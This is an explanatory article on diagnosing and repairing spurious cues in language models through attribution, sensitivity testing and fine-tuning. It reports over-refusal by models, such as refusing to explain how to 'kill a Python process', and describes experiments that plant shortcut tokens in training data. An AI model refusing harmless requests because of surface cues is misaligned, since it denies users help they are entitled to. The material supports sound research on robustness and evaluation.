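# Using sensitivity analysis and feature attribution to guide fine-tuning that repairs model vulnerabilities

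## How a diagnosis becomes fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained language model on a smaller set of examples to change how it behaves. Developers use it to teach new tasks and to remove faults. One common fault is that the model's answer depends on something in the input that should not determine it. For instance, a chatbot may refuse to explain how to kill a Python process, which only means stopping a running program, because the request contains the word "kill". A word, phrase or piece of context with this effect is called a cue. Usually the model has learned a shortcut, which is a rule that ties the cue to an answer because the two occurred together in training.

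Developers use two kinds of tests to look for cues. Feature attribution scores how much each part of an input, such as a word, contributed to the model's output. Sensitivity analysis changes one part of the input at a time and measures how much the output changes. A repair is fine-tuning that targets a fault found by either kind of test. Some repairs remove the fault in general, but a patch is a repair that works only on the perturbations used to find the fault or train it away.

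### Find, repair, retest

Repairing a model is a cycle of finding a fault, choosing a repair, fine-tuning and testing again. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, applied this cycle to a small classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The classifier got 94% of held-out posts right, but attribution scores showed that it relied on words from message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The researchers then showed crowd workers with no training in machine learning ten predictions at a time, with explanations. The workers marked words that should not matter, and the researchers deleted those words from the data and retrained the classifier. They did this for three rounds. Accuracy rose on a separate collection of web pages about religion,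 which the workers never saw.

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021), in *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, found 15 studies that broadly follow a loop in which the system explains its predictions, a person gives feedback, and the developer updates the model. Only two of the 15 worked on pre-trained language models. For medical images and heart recordings, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, describe a four-step version called Reveal2Revise, which has a separate re-evaluation step whose results feed the next round. The loop can also run without changing the model. Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction*, evaluate a prompt, collect the cases where the answer is wrong or unstable, have a language model propose new prompts from those cases, and keep the best new prompt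 if it beats the old one. Giving stability and accuracy equal weight made answers more stable but sometimes modestly less accurate.

### Scoring the words

A language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers called its embedding. The simplest attribution score is the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when those numbers change slightly. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) scores a whole prompt by the length of the gradient of the next token's log probability.

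Gradients have a blind spot, for which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-line example. Take a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input x goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 from there on. At x = 2 the function is flat, so the gradient is zero and x gets no credit, although x is the only thing that moved the output from 0 to 1. Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along the straight line from a neutral baseline x′ to the actual input x:

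$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here F is the model's output, i indexes the input numbers, and α runs from 0 at the baseline x′ to 1 at the input x. For text, the recommended baseline is an embedding of all zeros. A word's score is the sum of the scores for the numbers in its embedding. The scores add up exactly to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points replaces the integral, and a developer can check this approximation by comparing the total score with the actual difference in output. In a question classifier, the method identified the name "charles" as a trigger for predicting a yes/no question.

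Masking is a cruder method that needs no gradients. It erases one word, runs the model again and measures how the output changes. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) defines a word's importance as the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label when the word is erased, averaged over examples. A negative score means the model does better without the word, which makes these cases the interesting ones for repair. One example in the paper is "bonehead", in a favourable review that spoke of the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer. The weakness of masking is that a sentence with a missing word may be unlike anything in the model's training data, so some of the change reflects the odd input rather than the word's importance.

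LIME and SHAP are two other common methods. LIME, from the same 2016 paper by Ribeiro and colleagues, repeatedly removes random subsets of words, fits a simple model to the results, and uses that model's weights as the scores. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gives each feature an importance value for a particular prediction, using a rule from game theory for dividing credit.

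These methods can disagree. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is zero for both, and the inputs are 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input that equals 1. The game-theoretic rule, which averages over the orders in which the inputs could change, splits the credit evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective. A diagnosis therefore depends partly on the choice of method, which is one reason to check a suspicious word by changing it and seeing whether the model's answer changes.

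### Measuring how much the answer moves

The flip rate is the share of cases in which rewording a prompt changes the answer. For one example i with K rewordings, Kolbeinsson and colleagues write it as

$$\text{flip rate}_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}_i^{(k)} \neq \hat{y}_i^{(0)}\big]$$

where ŷ with a superscript 0 is the answer to the original prompt, ŷ with a superscript k is the answer to rewording k, and the bracket counts 1 when they differ. Many studies use a stricter version, which counts an example as flipped if any rewording changes the answer. That number grows with the number of rewordings tried, as *PSF-Med* (2026) demonstrates on a medical model that answers questions about chest X-rays. With three paraphrases per question, 12.4% of questions flipped at least once, while only 4.8% of individual question-paraphrase pairs disagreed. Comparing flip rates before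 and after a repair makes sense only if both tests used the same number of rewordings.

The direction of a flip also matters. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) separates flips that turn a right answer wrong from those that turn a wrong answer right, and a repair that removes only the second kind does harm. Some answers also change between runs of the same prompt, so *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measures this variation separately from variation across irrelevant changes to the prompt. The first measurement is needed to tell how much of the second is due to wording.

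The other common measure is the standard deviation of a model's benchmark accuracy across n prompt templates that word the questions differently. It is easy to misread because the scoring method can inflate it. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports a standard deviation of 0.28 for the model Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, when answers were scored by the likelihood of each option. The figure fell to 0.005 when a second language model judged whether the written answers were correct. Fine-tuning to reduce the 0.28 would therefore have mostly targeted an effect of the scoring method rather than a weakness in the model.

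Wording still affected some answers, despite the standard deviation of only 0.005. In the same study, human annotators marked Gemma-2's answers to 50 of these questions under all 12 templates. Correctness was the same under every template for 43 questions (86%) and varied for the other seven. The standard deviation is calculated from each template's average score, so gains and losses on individual questions can cancel out. It also doesn't register when a model gives a different wrong answer each time, an objection that *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) relays from earlier work. *What Did I Do Wrong?* (2024) warns that the standard deviation can mislead when the values are not normally distributed, as in its own results.

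A model with high accuracy can still flip often. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) reports a medical model with 78.7% accuracy that flipped on 74% of its predictions. Targeted fine-tuning reduced this to 13%. The flip rate is more useful than accuracy for finding cues because a developer can inspect the particular examples that flipped.

Attribution and sensitivity are related mathematically. Liu and Chu use a first-order approximation to show that when two prompts have the same meaning, the log probability differs between them by at most the length of the gradient times the distance between the model's internal representations of the prompts. Keeping either the gradient or the distance small therefore keeps the answer steady. The approximation is good only when the representations are close, and in the models they tested, the distance grew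 from layer to layer.

### A toy refusal classifier

A classifier small enough to compute by hand shows what can go wrong. It sums the weights of the words in a request, adds a constant (the bias), and converts the total z into a probability of refusal, 1/(1 + e^−z). The weights are 2.5 for "kill", −0.5 for "Python", −0.5 for "process", and 0 for other words unless stated. The bias is −0.5. The test request, "kill a Python process", comes from *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a collection of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

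The total is 2.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, which gives a refusal probability of 0.73. Masking "kill" lowers the total to −1.5 and the probability to 0.18, so the word's masking score is 0.55. The plain gradient for the word's presence is 0.49. Integrated gradients, starting from an empty request with a refusal probability of 0.38, gives 0.59 to "kill" and −0.12 each to "Python" and "process". These scores sum to 0.35, the difference between 0.73 and 0.38, as completeness requires. The scores for "kill" differ slightly, but all three methods attribute the refusal mainly to that word.

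Suppose the repair fully achieves its aim and sets the weight of "kill" to exactly zero. The refusal probability for the request drops to 0.18. An attribution test on "kill" and a sensitivity test that masks it both return zero, so the fault is gone by both diagnostics.

Then a user asks how to "murder a Python process". If "murder" has its own weight of 2.5, the total is 1 again and the refusal probability is back to 0.73. The repair changed the weight of only one word, because the classifier had a separate weight for each word and no general rule about violent verbs in programming that the repair could have corrected.

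Real networks learn words in relation to each other, so a repair on "kill" may well partly carry over to "murder". Yet something like the toy result does occur in trained networks. Li and colleagues found that one dimension of a widely used set of word embeddings dominated almost every task they tried. When they removed it and retrained the models, another dimension became dominant. Both dimensions correlated with word frequency. The models spread their reliance over most of the remaining dimensions only after both were removed.

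### Three routes from finding to repair

A large language model has no single weight for "kill" that developers could set to zero, so they have to change what the model learns from. There are three main ways to do this.

The most direct way to use a diagnosis is to write new training examples. A counterfactual example is an existing example minimally edited so that either the correct label changes, or a cue changes and the label does not. For the toy fault, that could mean pairing a helpful answer to "kill a Python process" with a refusal of "kill a person". Developers can use attribution to choose which words to build the examples around. For instance, in *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) mask the tokens of harmful requests to find those that most affect refusal, then generate harmless requests containing them.

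A second method is to penalise the attribution itself. Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, add a term to the training objective that grows when chosen words receive attribution. This lowered the toxicity score for "I am gay" from 0.915 to 0.141.

The remaining route is consistency training, which trains a model to respond to a prompt containing a cue as it does to the same prompt without the cue. *Flip-Flop Consistency* does this for rewordings of a prompt and needs no labelled answers. Liu and colleagues combine their new examples with a consistency term for the formatting around a request.

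Each method can produce a fix that is too narrow. New examples cover only the words and situations that someone thought to include, and a penalty covers only the words on a list, which may not include "murder". Consistency training doesn't need a word list, but someone still has to choose which changes to make to the requests. A model that refuses every version of a harmless request is also perfectly consistent, so another part of the training has to teach it the right answer.

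### How far a repair can hold

Retesting on the original prompts answers very little. What matters is how far from them the repair still works, and there are several distances to try:

1. **New inputs with the same cue.** After the repair, the toy classifier gives "kill a Python script" a refusal probability of 0.27, down from 0.82. It passes.
2. **New wording of the cue.** "Murder a Python process" still scores 0.73, so it fails.
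3. **New position.** Moving "kill" to the end of the request makes no difference to the toy classifier, which ignores word order. Language models do not ignore it, and for them this is a real test.
4. **New cue types.** A repair aimed at alarming words might leave a model just as dependent on some other kind of cue. Liu and colleagues found that safety training had tied refusals both to sensitive words and to the formatting that wraps a user's message.
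5. **Natural data from another source.** Here nobody has planted or edited anything, and the cues are whatever real users or documents happen to contain.

These levels are not strictly ordered, since the toy classifier passes on position but fails on wording. A repair needs testing at each level with held-out cues, meaning cue types, wordings or positions that the developer kept out of training.

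Ribeiro and colleagues compared their newsgroup classifier with a version trained on data from which they had removed many of the misleading words by hand. The uncleaned classifier scored higher on the original test, 94.0% against 88.6%, because the test data had the same headers as the training data and the classifier could rely on them. On religious web pages, it scored 57.3%, not far above chance, while the cleaned version scored 69.0%. Removing the words that people had recognised as misleading therefore helped, but the cleaned version still scored nearly 20 points lower on the web pages than on the newsgroups.

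A public test set also becomes less informative once developers train on its prompts, because a good score may show only that the model has learned them. In *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs*, Pu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) therefore generate new prompts for each model. They train a small classifier to imitate the model's refusals, apply integrated gradients to find its trigger words, and have another model write harmless requests around them. The resulting prompts are new to the model, but because they all come from one method of finding triggers, they may miss cues that the method cannot detect.

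A repair should also be checked for damage to legitimate uses of the cue. "Kill" is a poor reason to refuse a programmer's request, but it is most of the reason to refuse "kill a person". In the toy classifier, where "person" has zero weight, the probability of refusing that request fell from 0.88 before the repair to 0.38 after it. A selective repair would have removed the harmful reliance on "kill" and kept the useful one. Röttger and colleagues included 200 unsafe prompts alongside 250 safe ones in their collection because a model that complies with everything would score perfectly on the safe prompts alone. An early Mistral model came close to this, refusing almost none of the safe prompts and also complying with very unsafe ones.

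The other check is on general ability, since fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples can make a model worse at unrelated tasks. Liu and colleagues test reasoning alongside refusals for this reason. However, a lower score does not always mean that the model has lost general ability. The cleaned newsgroup classifier lost more than five points on its original test, but at least part of the lost accuracy had come only from the headers. Tasks in which the cue plays no part show more clearly how much fine-tuning has weakened the model.

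## What theory predicts when cues are repaired one at a time

Setting the weight of "kill" to zero in the toy classifier did not change the weight of "murder". Training on edited examples, however, also changes how much the model relies on features that nobody edited. Several simple mathematical models predict whether that reliance rises or falls.

### Editing one feature out of several

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, study counterfactual examples with a linear classifier. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and two groups of features. Robust features, x_r, have the same relationship to the label in training and after deployment. Spurious features, x_s, also go with the label in training, but that relationship can change later. Both are Gaussian:

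$$x_r \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_r, \sigma_r^2 I), \qquad x_s \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_s, \sigma_s^2 I)$$

The two groups play the same role in these formulas, so they cannot be distinguished from the training data. A classifier fitted by least squares gives weight to both.

An edit then turns each example into its counterfactual by flipping the label and shifting the robust features by −2yμ_r, to where the opposite class usually lies. The spurious features, x_s, stay the same. Every value of x_s now occurs equally often with both labels, so x_s no longer predicts the label and the best fit gives it zero weight. The method is appealing because it doesn't require anyone to know what the spurious features are.

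However, this works only if the edits change all the robust features. Suppose there are two sets, x_r1 and x_r2, and the edits change only x_r1. Then x_r2 stays put while the label flips, just as x_s does, and the classifier learns to ignore both:

$$\hat{w}_{\text{inc}} = \big[\Sigma_{r1}^{-1}\mu_{r1},\; 0,\; 0\big]$$

Here Σ_r1 is the covariance matrix of the edited features. In the paper's illustration, a text mentions two children eating a pizza, and an editor makes the statement "the two children are eating something" false by changing "eating" to "drinking". Pairs like this teach a model to use the verb but don't teach it to use the number, so it may classify a statement about three children as true.

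Whether the repaired classifier is worse than the original depends on how much of the robust signal the edits covered. Call that share a, and suppose that all variances are 1 and that the robust and spurious signals are equally strong. Joshi and He measure error as the average squared gap between a classifier's output and that of an ideal classifier that uses all the robust features and nothing else. The original classifier's error is 1/6. According to their Proposition 1, the repaired classifier's error is higher than that whenever a is below about 0.767, but the proof omits a term for the correlation between the edited and unedited robust features. With the term restored, the repaired classifier's error is (1 − a)/(2(1 + a)), which is higher than 1/6 whenever a is below 0.5. The correction lowers the threshold, but edits that cover too little of the robust signal still make the classifier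 worse.

In *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023) derive the same neglect of unedited features from a different kind of linear classifier and call it myopia. Under the settings above, their formula also gives a break-even point of one half. They add two training constraints that help the model keep the unedited features, which improved performance on data from other sources by 1.0% to 5.9%.

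### An example with three features

Suppose a classifier sees two valid features, which match the label 80% and 90% of the time, and a spurious one, which matches it 95% of the time in training but 50% after deployment. The three features are independent given the label. A developer pairs every training example with a copy in which the 80% feature and the label are both flipped.

The first feature still matches the label 80% of the time in the copies. The label changes in the copies but the second feature does not, so that feature matches in 90% of the originals and 10% of the copies, or 50% overall. The spurious feature matches in 95% of the originals and 5% of the copies, which is also 50% overall. Neither helps predict the label, so the classifier relies on the first feature alone and scores 80% after deployment.

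| Classifier | Accuracy on the original data | Accuracy after deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the spurious feature alone | 95% | 50% |
| Makes the best use of all three | 96.7% | 85% |
| Repaired, first feature edited | 80% | 80% |
| Repaired, both valid features edited together | 90% | 90% |

So the repaired classifier greatly improves on one that used only the spurious feature, but it falls short of the 90% accuracy that was available. It is also less accurate than an unrepaired classifier that uses all three features. The best way to combine the three is a majority vote. After deployment, both valid features are right in 72% of cases, which settles the vote. In another 26%, exactly one of them is right and the spurious feature decides the vote, correctly half the time. The majority vote is therefore right in 72% + 13% = 85% of cases.

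The developer here edited the weaker of the two valid features. Editing only the stronger one would have given 90%. So whether a repair helps depends on which feature the editors happened to choose and how heavily the original model relied on the cue, and a developer may not know either.

### What happened with edits by crowd workers

Joshi and He tested the prediction on two existing collections of examples that crowd workers had edited. One came from SNLI, in which a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They sorted the edits by type and, for each type, fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on 700 original examples and their 700 edited versions. The baseline was RoBERTa fine-tuned on a similar number of ordinary SNLI examples. The rows below are training sets, the columns are types of edit in the test set, and the figures are accuracy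 in percent.

| Training data | Word swaps | Insertions | Phrase changes | Quantifiers | Negation | Deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Word swaps | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase changes | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Results from the first two edited training sets match the theory's predictions. The model trained on insertions gained more than four points on insertions but lost 14 on negation. Training on phrase changes transferred better, probably because that category is broad enough to include much of what the other categories cover.

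The other collection came from BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, and supports the theory less well. Training on negation edits raised accuracy on negation from 62.6% to 72.9% and lowered accuracy on word swaps and phrase changes by two or three points, which is close to the variation between runs. But training on word swaps raised accuracy above the baseline on all five types of edit in the test, including from 61.0% to 70.8% on quantifiers. Only 683 of the 9,427 training examples were edits, so the model still trained mostly on ordinary questions.

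Joshi and He's second conclusion is that edited examples can strengthen a spurious correlation already in the data. This effect comes from the way people edit, not from the linear model, in which incomplete edits still reduce the weight of the spurious features to zero. Adding "not" is an easy way to turn a true statement into a contradiction, and SNLI sentences containing "not" were already mostly contradictions, so the crowd workers' edits made the imbalance worse. On test examples where a negation word appears without a contradiction, accuracy was 63.3% after training on ordinary examples and 55.7% after training on edited ones. On a separate test that appends the irrelevant phrase "and false is not true", accuracy was 57.5% with ordinary examples and 49.6% with edited ones.

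Accuracy on MNLI, a similar task with text from several genres, rose as the researchers included more types of edit in a training set fixed at 1,400 examples. When they instead collected more of the same edits, edited data gave worse results on MNLI than ordinary SNLI data beyond about 2,000 examples.

### Invariance to a named cue

A different line of theory starts from the goal of a repair instead of the edits. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define what it would mean for a model to pass every possible sensitivity test for a cue. Let Z be the thing that should not matter, such as the sentiment of a product review, and let X(z) be the text as it would have been if Z had taken the value z and everything else had stayed the same. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

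$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'$$

Nobody can check this directly, because each review exists in only one version. Veitch and colleagues therefore derive weaker conditions that researchers can test on ordinary data. Which condition applies depends on whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label. When the label causes the text, as a film's star rating shapes its review, an invariant classifier's predictions must be independent of Z among reviews with the same rating. The text causes the label when readers vote on whether a review is helpful. If the only other link between sentiment and votes is a shared cause, such as the type of product, predictions must be independent of Z across all reviews.

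A developer can turn either condition into a training penalty, but choosing the wrong one can make the model less robust. The researchers fine-tuned the language model BERT to predict whether an Amazon product had the category tag "Clothing", a case where the label causes the text. They then swapped positive and negative adjectives in the reviews. The matching penalty made predictions more stable under the swaps, while the mismatched one made the model more sensitive to them than with no penalty. The matching condition is necessary but not sufficient for invariance, because it compares distributions of predictions, which can be similar even when individual predictions flip.

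In return, the invariant classifier that does best on the training data is guaranteed, under certain conditions, to be the best invariant classifier in any deployment setting where only the non-causal link between Z and the label has changed. The guarantee covers only the cue that the developer named as Z, so a model can be perfectly invariant to sentiment and still depend on the brand name.

Full invariance can also remove useful information. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed review, which is more helpful, but a classifier invariant to sentiment cannot use detail that sentiment has influenced. Likewise, full invariance to "kill" would rule out a selective repair.

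Counterfactual examples, which seem to be a direct way to achieve invariance, depend on someone guessing how the text would have changed. *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro, 2022) shows how a sensible guess can fail. In its example, 90% of reviewers are straightforward and 10% are sarcastic. Straightforward reviewers write positively about products they like and negatively about products they dislike. Sarcastic reviewers write neutrally about products they like and positively about products they dislike.

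An editor who sees a positive review will assume the writer liked the product, which is right nine times out of ten, and write a negative version as the counterfactual. Training on this pair teaches the model to treat positive and negative reviews alike. If the writer was being sarcastic, the counterfactual would have been neutral. The editor never writes that version, so the model may still treat neutral reviews differently. If the training data already include neutral reviews from sarcastic writers, editing those would close the gap in this example. Mouli and colleagues prove that augmentation based on the likeliest context never imposes more invariance than the full definition requires and sometimes imposes less. The theorem doesn't estimate how often this matters in practice. Their remedy is to write edits for every likely context, which applies equally when a language model does the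 editing.

### Why a second shortcut may replace the first

The danger discussed so far is that a model underuses good features. A repaired model may also start to rely more on another bad feature, and two findings about how neural networks learn suggest why.

Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to find the simplest feature that works. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measure a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes with it. They built images that stacked a handwritten digit above a picture of a car or truck, always pairing zeros with cars and ones with trucks. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy using the digit alone. Scrambling the vehicles did not change their answers, although a network trained only on the vehicles got 95.4% right.

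The networks' bias toward simple features persisted even when it lowered accuracy. In a synthetic dataset with one simple feature that was at most 95% accurate and many complex ones that were 100% accurate, the networks used only the simple one and scored about 95%. When the researchers removed it and trained again, the networks learned the complex features and scored 100%. Accuracy improved because every remaining feature was valid. If the next simplest feature in a real dataset is another cue, removing the first would produce another shortcut. This fits the result with word embeddings, where removing one dominant dimension made another dominant.

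The other finding, gradient starvation, explains how the first feature hinders the learning of others. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term for the way frequent features slow the learning of rare ones. Training changes a model in proportion to its remaining error. With the usual loss for classification, the push from each example is 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. When a cue raises p from 0.5 to 0.99, the push falls from 0.5 to 0.01, leaving the model with fifty times less push to learn any other feature in that example.

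*Gradient Starvation* (2020) proves a version of this for two features that occur together to some extent. When one feature is stronger than the other, strengthening it more reduces the network's final response to the weaker one. The paper illustrates this with a chess book that marks the best move in each position with a red arrow. A network that learns to follow the arrows makes no errors on the book, so further training on it wouldn't teach the network chess. Erasing the arrows brings the errors back, and training then pushes the network to learn something else. It might learn chess, but if the book also printed the winning piece in bold, it would probably learn to follow the bold type.

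This suggests another kind of repair, which helps the model learn other features without removing the cue. The same paper tests a penalty on the size of the network's outputs, which stops any single feature from making it too confident. The task was to classify handwritten digits whose colour usually matched the label in training and usually contradicted it in testing. Ordinary training scored 91.1% on the training data and 23.7% on the test. With the penalty, the scores were 70.0% and 68.4%, where label noise limited any method to 75%. The researchers tuned the settings on the test data, which inflates the result. When they removed the digits and left only the colour, both networks scored 9.4%, so the repaired one had still learned the cue. It was less confident about colour, so the shape of the digit could override it. An attribution test could make a repair like this look unsuccessful,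 because it would still show colour contributing to the predictions.

Experiments have found cases in which models replaced one cue with another. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, made pictures of cars in which both the background and a nearby object matched the type of car 95% of the time in training and 50% in testing. Methods for removing shortcuts often reduced reliance on one cue but increased reliance on the other. In language tasks, Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, found that methods for removing known biases can make models rely more on hidden ones. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) tested four methods on ten language models and found that reducing one social bias often worsened others.

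*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) proves that a shortcut exists for any classifier whose accuracy is above zero and below 100%. This includes a model that still makes some errors after its cues have been repaired one by one. But the paper defines a shortcut broadly, as any feature that the model wrongly relies on more than it does on the correct one, and the theorem doesn't identify the feature or limit how much harm it does.

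### Where language models depart from the theory

Joshi and He's linear model assumes that every training example has an edited partner, but developers usually mix edited examples into a larger set. When Joshi and He edited only 10% of 7,000 SNLI examples, training on insertions no longer reduced accuracy on word swaps or negation. Accuracy on word swaps was 80.4%, compared with a baseline of 79.9%, and accuracy on negation was about 77% for both. The neglect of unedited features is therefore a much more serious risk for a small fine-tuning set made up entirely of pairs.

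Simplicity bias and gradient starvation are theories mostly about networks that learn their features from scratch. A language model already has many features before fine-tuning, so a complex feature may be as easy to use as a simple one. Repair can still lower accuracy, however. On MNLI, edited SNLI data made little difference to BERT (60.2% against 59.7%) but lowered the accuracy of RoBERTa, which had more pretraining, from 73.8% to 70.0%. A plausible reason is that RoBERTa could already learn more robust features from ordinary examples, so it had more robustness to lose. Both models are small and old, and the result may not carry over to current ones.

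Features are also hard to define in a language model. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note that earlier demonstrations of simplicity bias used partly artificial data because the field had no general definition of a feature. Nobody can count the straight pieces in the boundary for "kill" and for "murder", so the theory cannot predict which cue will take over. Most of these results also assume a choice between two labels, and Veitch and colleagues say it isn't obvious how to extend theirs to question answering, let alone open-ended replies.

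The predictions are still specific enough to test:

| Prediction | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Training neglects unedited features | Train on one type of edit and test on the others, against ordinary data of the same size | Accuracy rises on the edited type and falls below the baseline elsewhere, less so when the edits are varied or few |
| Likeliest-context edits leave gaps | Write edits for the usual context and test on rarer ones | Flips disappear in the usual context and remain in the rare ones |
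| A second cue replaces the first | Plant two cues, repair one, and measure reliance on each before and after | Reliance on the second cue rises above its level before the repair |
| A strong cue starves the others | Plant the first cue at several strengths before training | The stronger the first cue, the less the model learns about the other features |

Testing the third prediction requires measuring reliance on the second cue both before and after the repair. In the toy classifier, the second cue, "murder", survived the repair. Replacement means that reliance on the second cue has increased, and measurements of the repaired model alone are not enough to distinguish this from survival. The experiment also needs a control model with the same amount of further training on ordinary examples, since any fine-tuning might change reliance on the second cue.

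## Experiments with deliberately planted faults

Nobody knows for certain which cues an ordinary language model relies on, so it is hard to tell whether a diagnosis is right. Researchers therefore plant a fault by tying a cue to an answer in the training data, and check that the trained model has learned the connection. They can then score an attribution method by whether it finds the cue, and a repair by how much it reduces the model's reliance on that cue.

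### Finding planted words

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted three kinds of word shortcut in classifiers of film reviews and online comments. In the simplest, a single token indicated the label. In another, that token indicated the label only if a second one appeared in the same text. In the last, the order of two tokens determined the label. The tokens were new to the vocabulary, so they had no other meaning. The researchers inserted them into copies of real examples, which made the training set 20% larger.

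Classifiers trained with the planted tokens scored at least 99.7% on test examples where only those tokens predicted the label, while classifiers trained without them scored 50%. Accuracy on ordinary test data fell by at most 0.6 points, so a normal test would have missed the fault.

The next step was to rank the words of each text by attribution score. The table gives the percentage of planted tokens that ranked at the top in short film-review sentences. The LSTM is an older kind of network than BERT and processes words in sequence.

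| Attribution method | BERT, one token | BERT, token in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, one token | LSTM, token in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 99 | 99 | 100 | 95 | 50 | 51 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 29 | 58 | 31 | 100 | 72 | 83 |
| LIME, 3,000 perturbations | 98 | 88 | 77 | 100 | 84 | 85 |

On BERT, the plain gradient did far better than integrated gradients, which was designed to fix a blind spot in the plain gradient. With the recommended baseline of all zeros, integrated gradients found the single planted token only 29% of the time. Using BERT's mask token as the baseline raised this to 71%. Averaging the plain gradient's components instead of taking its length lowered the share of planted tokens it found in BERT to between 34% and 46% across all the datasets.

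The LSTM results also show that success on the single token didn't guarantee success on pairs. A developer who suspects a certain kind of cue can therefore plant a similar one in the same type of model and see which method finds it. These results come from one training run per model, and both models are small by current standards.

### Cues nobody suspects

A ranking that puts the cue first most helps someone who can recognise it as a cue. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the case where investigators don't know what to look for. They trained image classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs in which a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background marked one class. To confirm the fault, they added the cue to images that a model had put in other classes and counted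 how many the model then moved to the marked class. They called a model faulty if more than 85% moved, and normal if fewer than 10% did for every cue. This check is a sensitivity test, and it works because the researchers knew which cue to add.

Attribution maps of the faulty models highlighted the tag and the stripes when these were in the image, but did not reliably reveal the blur. Maps of normal models also gave false alarms. The researchers scored each map's similarity to an ideal map that highlighted only the cue, with 1 meaning identical. For tagged dog photographs, plain gradient maps scored 0.71 for the faulty model and 0.76 for a normal model that ignored the tag. A developer who used these maps to retest a successfully repaired model might therefore wrongly conclude that the repair had failed.

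In one study, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. The median rating for a faulty classifier was 4 when participants saw only its predictions and 3 when they also saw attribution maps. A warning about spurious signals did not change either median. The rating fell to 2 only when participants had both the warning and a different kind of explanation, which tests for concepts named in advance. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may reveal unknown cues.

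Results could be better for text than for images, because an odd word at the top of a list may be easier to notice than a blurred background. Bastings and colleagues did not test this with people.

### When the context repeats a cue

Long prompts often contain the same information more than once, which can make attribution miss a cue. Suppose a model refuses whenever either of two retrieved passages contains an alarming instruction. Its output is F(a, b) = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), where a and b are 1 if the passage is present and 0 if not. When both passages are present, the output is 1, and masking only one of them leaves it at 1, so each gets a masking score of zero. Integrated gradients, with a baseline where both passages are absent, gives each a score of 0.5.

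Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, propose a score called RISE, which credits a piece of context only for what the rest of the context doesn't already supply:

$$\mathrm{RISE}(C_i) = \frac{\Delta_i}{\sum_j \Delta_j + \varepsilon}, \qquad \Delta_i = I\big(C_i;\, \hat{T} \mid \mathcal{C}_{\setminus i}\big)$$

Here C_i is one piece of context, such as a retrieved passage, and T̂ is the model's probability distribution for the next token. The conditional mutual information I measures how much C_i reveals about T̂ given the remaining context. The small constant ε prevents division by zero.

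The score keeps repetition from looking like agreement between independent sources. But two exact duplicates both score zero, as they do with masking, so adding a copy of a passage that had a positive score reduces that passage's score to zero. This contradicts another result in the paper, that adding redundant context leaves the original scores unchanged.

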